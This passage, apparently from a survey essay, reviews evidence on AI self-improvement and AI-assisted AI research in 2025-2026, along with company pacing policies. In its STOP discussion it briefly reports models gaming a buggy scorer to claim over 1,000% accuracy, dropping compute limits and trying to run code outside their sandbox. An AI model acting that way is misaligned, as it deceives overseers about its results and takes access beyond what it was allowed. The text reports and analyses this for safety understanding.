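SEAL's performance on earlier tasks also gradually declines with successive self-edits. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can reject or scale down edits that would cause too much forgetting. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a copy of the model from before the update writes practice questions and answers on older tasks, and the model trains on these along with the new material. In tests on small models, this reduced forgetting while keeping the gains on new tasks.

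SEAL is closer to ordinary learning than it first appears, because the model chooses what to study but the training method stays fixed. Thórisson and colleagues' strict definition would exclude it. It would score higher on Goertzel's measure of degree, because a language model's intelligence depends heavily on its weights. The forgetting shows why a series of individually useful changes may not produce a better system.

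### Why the gains level off

A scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that an agent with a fixed model must eventually reach a ceiling. They think rewriting the scaffold can still make new kinds of change possible before then, but they only propose an experiment to test this. On a public coding benchmark, they found that the gain from each extra round of revision shrinks towards zero, perhaps partly because the remaining tasks are fewer and harder.

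Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could rewrite its own training program to produce a new model. They did not try this because training a large model takes so much computing power.

The loops also depend on the tests used to score their programs. In STOP, a mistake in the scoring code let one program reach an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by returning its answers in an unexpected shape. When the model rewrote the improver, it also left out limits on computing use, and the versions that ignored those limits scored better. In 10,000 improvement attempts, GPT-4 apparently tried to run code outside its protected environment 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5, and a warning did not reduce the rate. These failures resemble that of EURISKO's H59, a rule that raised its score by being credited with other rules' discoveries.

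Coding is a favourable case because a computer can test a program by running it. The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that the main obstacle to autonomous self-improvement is checking results. If an AI can't check whether its latest change is good, the process may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

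In the main experiments, people also set the rules for testing agents and choosing parents, and the agents could not change them. This restriction limits self-modification, but without it, changing the test might be easier for an agent than passing it. Lenat protected a core of EURISKO's code for a similar reason.

### A threshold or a gradual rise

STOP looks like good evidence for a capability threshold, since GPT-4 made its improver better and the weaker models made theirs worse. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports similar evidence from the hyperagent design. Three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes with it, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes a general threshold of complexity, like the one von Neumann described for machines that build other machines. Below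 it, self-improvement would remain partial, depend on outside help or be liable to break down.

But a small change in ability can produce a sharp change in results. Suppose each modification adds one point with probability *p* and otherwise takes one away. A loop that keeps every modification gains an average of 2*p* − 1 points per round. A model with *p* = 0.45 therefore loses 0.1 points per round on average, while a slightly better model with *p* = 0.55 gains 0.1.

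Good tests can remove this threshold. If the loop rejects every harmful change, the average gain is *p* points per round, so the two models gain 0.45 and 0.55 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to rejecting every harmful change than STOP does. On SWE-bench, nearly half of the new agents it produced could no longer edit code, but the system discarded them and kept improving. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress with the same language model. So how capable a model must be depends partly on how well the loop recovers from mistakes.

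The kind of ability matters too, because no single scale of general or programming ability explains which models succeeded at self-modification. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved nearly all of Polyglot with the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold but could not produce useful changes to a hyperagent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, had done so in the original coding experiment. GPT-3.5 likewise did well on STOP's puzzle but failed to improve the improver.

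Liu and colleagues compared two base models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, in the same loop, with the same number of tests and self-modifications. Qwen3-Coder-Next is more than twice as large and specialised for programming, but weaker at general reasoning. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the smaller model's agent improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the larger model's agent from 33.3% to 41.7%. The researchers concluded that a self-improving agent needs to reason well about why it failed, and that size and programming skill are not enough.

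The final scores overstate the support for this, because most of the gap between the two agents was there at the start. The agent with the weaker reasoner gained five tasks and the other gained six. The better reasoner solved a larger share of the tasks it had initially failed, 6 of 19 compared with 5 of 40. The results show no sign of a threshold between the two models and are consistent with an advantage that grows gradually with reasoning ability, but two models and one benchmark are too few to establish that.

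The experiments suggest that the ability to make useful changes rises gradually rather than appearing at a single threshold of intelligence. Particular loops do require a minimum level of ability, which a weak model may lack. Some agents met that requirement while they were still far from being able to do an AI researcher's job, which counts against the strictest form of the late view. But self-modification contributed less than new models did. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 68.3% on its SWE-bench tasks before its agent had changed anything, which was higher than the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines scored in 2025 after all their self-modification. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differed, but much of the progress between those experiments came from people training better models.

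## AI systems that help build their successors, 2025 and 2026

People at a few AI companies trained those better models. They wrote the training code, chose the data and decided what to try next, and the models contributed little until they had become good programmers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026, describes this change within the company.

### From pasted snippets to autonomous agents

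From 2021 to 2023, people at Anthropic built the first Claude by writing code and documents, much like staff at any technology company. Over the next two years, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into their own files. Agents that could write and edit whole files followed in 2025. By mid-2026, agents could also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives the date of the last stage, in which models build and train their successors, as "20XX".

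The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, so any help that Claude gave to its own development in those years was too small to show in this measure. The amount began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Claude wrote a few percent of the merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

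Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code exaggerate the gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, compares this with a self-reported gain of about twofold from its own research, and notes that both reports contain cautions. OpenAI has measured effort instead. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although in June 2026 the agents' total effort was still below the people's.

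Claude helps most when someone else has set the goal. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized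 models.

A model's judgment about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes before they are able to replace researchers.

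The work that stays with people limits the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the total speedup is:

**1/((1 − p) + p/s)**

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the total speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Doing the same 80% a hundred times as fast raises the total only to about 4.8, and the speedup cannot exceed 5 unless AI takes over some of the remaining 20%. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because Claude produced code faster than people could review it.

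### Building a successor

Claude writes programs, runs experiments and repairs failed training jobs for Anthropic, which then trains a separate model that benefits from the results. Claude's own weights stay the same, and it can keep running after the new model is trained. None of this is a program editing itself in the way that Yudkowsky or Schmidhuber imagined, though agents that rewrite their own scaffolds come closer to literal self-modification.

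This arrangement is closer to the one Good described, in which machines design better machines. It counts as self-modification only if "the system" means the whole company, including its models, staff, code and computers. On that reading, it resembles the third of Yudkowsky's epochs, when the AI does a significant share of the work and people supply nearly all the creativity. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence*).

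The difference between a system that rewrites itself and one that helps build a successor also matters for safety. A Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite served its existing goals, whereas a new language model gets its goals from its own training, with no guarantee that they will match those of the model that helped build it. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors. But training a model takes long enough for people to test each generation before using it to develop the next.

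In 2025, Google DeepMind measured a small gain from using its Gemini language models to speed up Gemini's own training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the basis for further proposals. One of the system's tasks was to find a better way to divide large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the work of training, into pieces that suit Google's chips. Its solution made these operations 23% faster on average than the engineers' version and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

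Here a model sped up its own company's training. But if Google used the saving for more training, the next Gemini would get only about 1% more, and would hardly be better at finding the next such saving. This improvement alone would give a feedback multiplier, *r*, close to zero. A company would need a great many gains of this size, or some much larger ones, for the feedback loop to matter.

### How the contribution grows with ability

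Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: a more capable model does more research work, that work makes the whole research effort more productive unless a shortage of computing power holds it back, and the more productive effort produces a still more capable model. To measure a closed loop, a study would have to follow all three links and then check whether the new model contributes more than the old one did. Published tests of research ability cover only parts of this process.

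*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results. It introduced eight new tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test could describe experiments but not write or run the code for them. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, did both on a single chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt.

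Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. They scored models by a "compute multiplier". If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The multiplier is the computing power an expert needs to get a result, divided by what the model needs to get the same result. It rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 0.07 for o1 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 for the last figure. It doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. By this estimate, a laboratory that had put GPT-4 in charge of its experiments in 2023 would have wasted most of its computing power, because an expert could have gotten the same results with about 3% of it. This is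 an example of self-improvement in a weak system using more resources than it returns.

The recent acceleration is in speed rather than in the quality of the final result. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the best results, they found a doubling every 14.6 months, with no significant break in the trend. They also classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions by novelty. Most tuned or combined known methods, some altered a known method, and none contained a structural part new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

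TasteVal probably overstates the models' ability in one respect, because every task came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from luck. Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied. However, Opus 5.5 cost about $282 per attempt and the experts about $9,123, so a laboratory could afford many more attempts by the model.

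TasteVal measures part of the first link, since nobody used the results to train a better experimenter. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model in which better experimental judgment alone might drive runaway progress, and the model's probability of that outcome rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend on single-chip tasks also holds for the much larger experiments at leading laboratories.

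The evidence is less favourable on choosing problems, which is a different skill from designing experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with papers that researchers went on to publish. The agents' proposals matched the papers much more often on the problem than on the method, and generating many more proposals didn't close the gap. Both benchmarks treat human choices as the standard, however, so a model would lose points for having a better idea than the researchers.

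Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, then had the papers' authors grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the failure to limits in creativity and judgment.

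The Kirgis study covers only the research step, since nobody used the agents' work to train a new model. It rests on only two papers, and companies have since released stronger models, so it reflects the state of mid-2026 better than that of December. Together with TasteVal, it suggests that models become useful first for programming, then for designing experiments, and only later for deciding what is worth investigating. If that order holds, a model can speed up its successor's development long before it could direct that work.

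### Whether progress has sped up, and why

Researchers have looked for the whole loop by asking whether AI companies are progressing faster than before. The closest study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusual access to the company. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusions.

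METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Davidson estimates that AI's extra work roughly doubles the speed of progress. In the simple model of reinvested improvement, a system that doubles the rate of progress has an *r* of about 0.5. That is high enough to justify considerable work on the means of improvement, but well below the level at which improvement would sustain itself.

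Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Testing an idea takes computing power as well as labour, and Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on AI progress:

**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45**

If AI multiplies the labour by 4, progress is about 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power, and about 2.9 times as fast if the company also doubles its computing power. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would buy more chips for them to use, and that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half once these chips are counted. A feedback loop that needs a matching supply of chips at each step is slower, and easier for outsiders to restrain, than one that runs on software alone.

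Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of capability began rising faster when the first reasoning models appeared. Companies were then using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. In a short post, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have made the same advance as OpenAI a year later.

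OpenAI's own figures raise a similar question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

**loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)**

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same unseen sample of its own code. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a probability of 60% gives about 0.51. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

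The timing fits a growing contribution from AI, but loss measures only the result of the research effort, not what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described its early 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers' delayed work arrived together, and the company then trained larger models in quick succession.

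The record also leaves out much of recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made the models far more capable. He also mentions, but doubts, a suspicion that the bend in the graph is a measurement artifact. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. In a note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tries to explain why the loss broke from its trend when two such indexes did not.

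If a backlog of human research caused the sudden fall in loss, the improvement should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI's contribution caused the fall and keeps growing, the improvement should stay as fast or speed up, even without a matching increase in computing power. By the end of 2026, too little time had passed to tell which explanation was right. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

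The METR assessment made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed without a shortage of chips rules out the strictest claims that limited computing power will prevent any acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a shortage at the next doubling.

### Feedback that came early

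Defenders of the early view can fairly reply that AI helped to improve AI well before 2025, when the systems were much weaker. Automatic methods tuned the settings of neural networks, and models learned from their own output.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small neural network to propose designs for larger ones. They trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on images, and used the result to train the small network. After 12,800 designs, it found one slightly better than the best comparable human design. The small network had no general knowledge and could not converse, so useful work on AI design did not require high general intelligence.

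But the search improved an image-recognition network, which was not used to propose designs in the next search. In the terms used here, *r* was close to zero, and the gains stopped when the search ended.

Training a model on its own output comes closer to feedback. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind introduced in 2017, became a stronger opponent for itself as it improved, so it produced better games to learn from. Each gain led to further gains, but the program was still learning in the ordinary way, as was AlphaZero.

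Eric Zelikman, who later worked on STOP, and his colleagues did something similar with language in *STaR* (2022). Their model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeated the process. On a test of common sense, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, almost the same as a model about 30 times its size that they had trained only to give answers.

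STaR supports both sides. Its model was very weak by 2026 standards, but it improved by learning from its own correct reasoning. However, Zelikman and colleagues found that the older GPT-2 produced too little correct reasoning to begin improving this way, even on arithmetic. Goertzel had made the same point about self-modifying systems in 2002.

Whether these cases count as early self-modification depends on the definition. They do not under Thórisson and colleagues' strict definition, since no system composed new programs for its own thinking. On Goertzel's scale of degree, they count to some extent, because a change to a network's design or weights can affect nearly everything it does. The cases refute the claim that feedback is useless until a system is fairly intelligent. They give less support to Yudkowsky's stronger hope that a primitive system would improve its own means of improvement,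 because in each case people supplied the method and decided what to do when it stopped producing gains.

### Safety policies that assume the late order

AI companies now treat the ability to do AI research as a danger that arrives with capable models. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

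Anthropic's October 2024 policy set one of its thresholds at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. According to METR, when Anthropic later asked staff about Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 thought it could replace such a researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

Such thresholds make sense only if weak systems cannot rapidly improve themselves. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan assumed, for safety's sake, that they could, and called for safeguards before an AI had general intelligence. For language models, the evidence favours the companies' assumption. Timing is still a problem, because if a skill doubles every three months, as the one TasteVal measures recently has, a model can be at half the threshold when a company tests it and its successor can reach the threshold three months later.

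Anthropic went beyond thresholds in November 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that laws on AI should include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and described steps the company was already taking. These included delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, according to a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

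The other step slows the loop directly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait doesn't change how much each generation achieves. If a generation takes four months, the wait makes it about 12% longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a two-week wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that an accelerating loop might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very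 small would take many years of slowdown. Two weeks could still be valuable if testers found a fault that would otherwise have passed into the next model and Anthropic was willing to extend the wait.

Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the objection, companies under a limit on pretraining alone would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better ways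 to train. The 14-day wait has a similar gap because it covers only the newest model, so Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous one.
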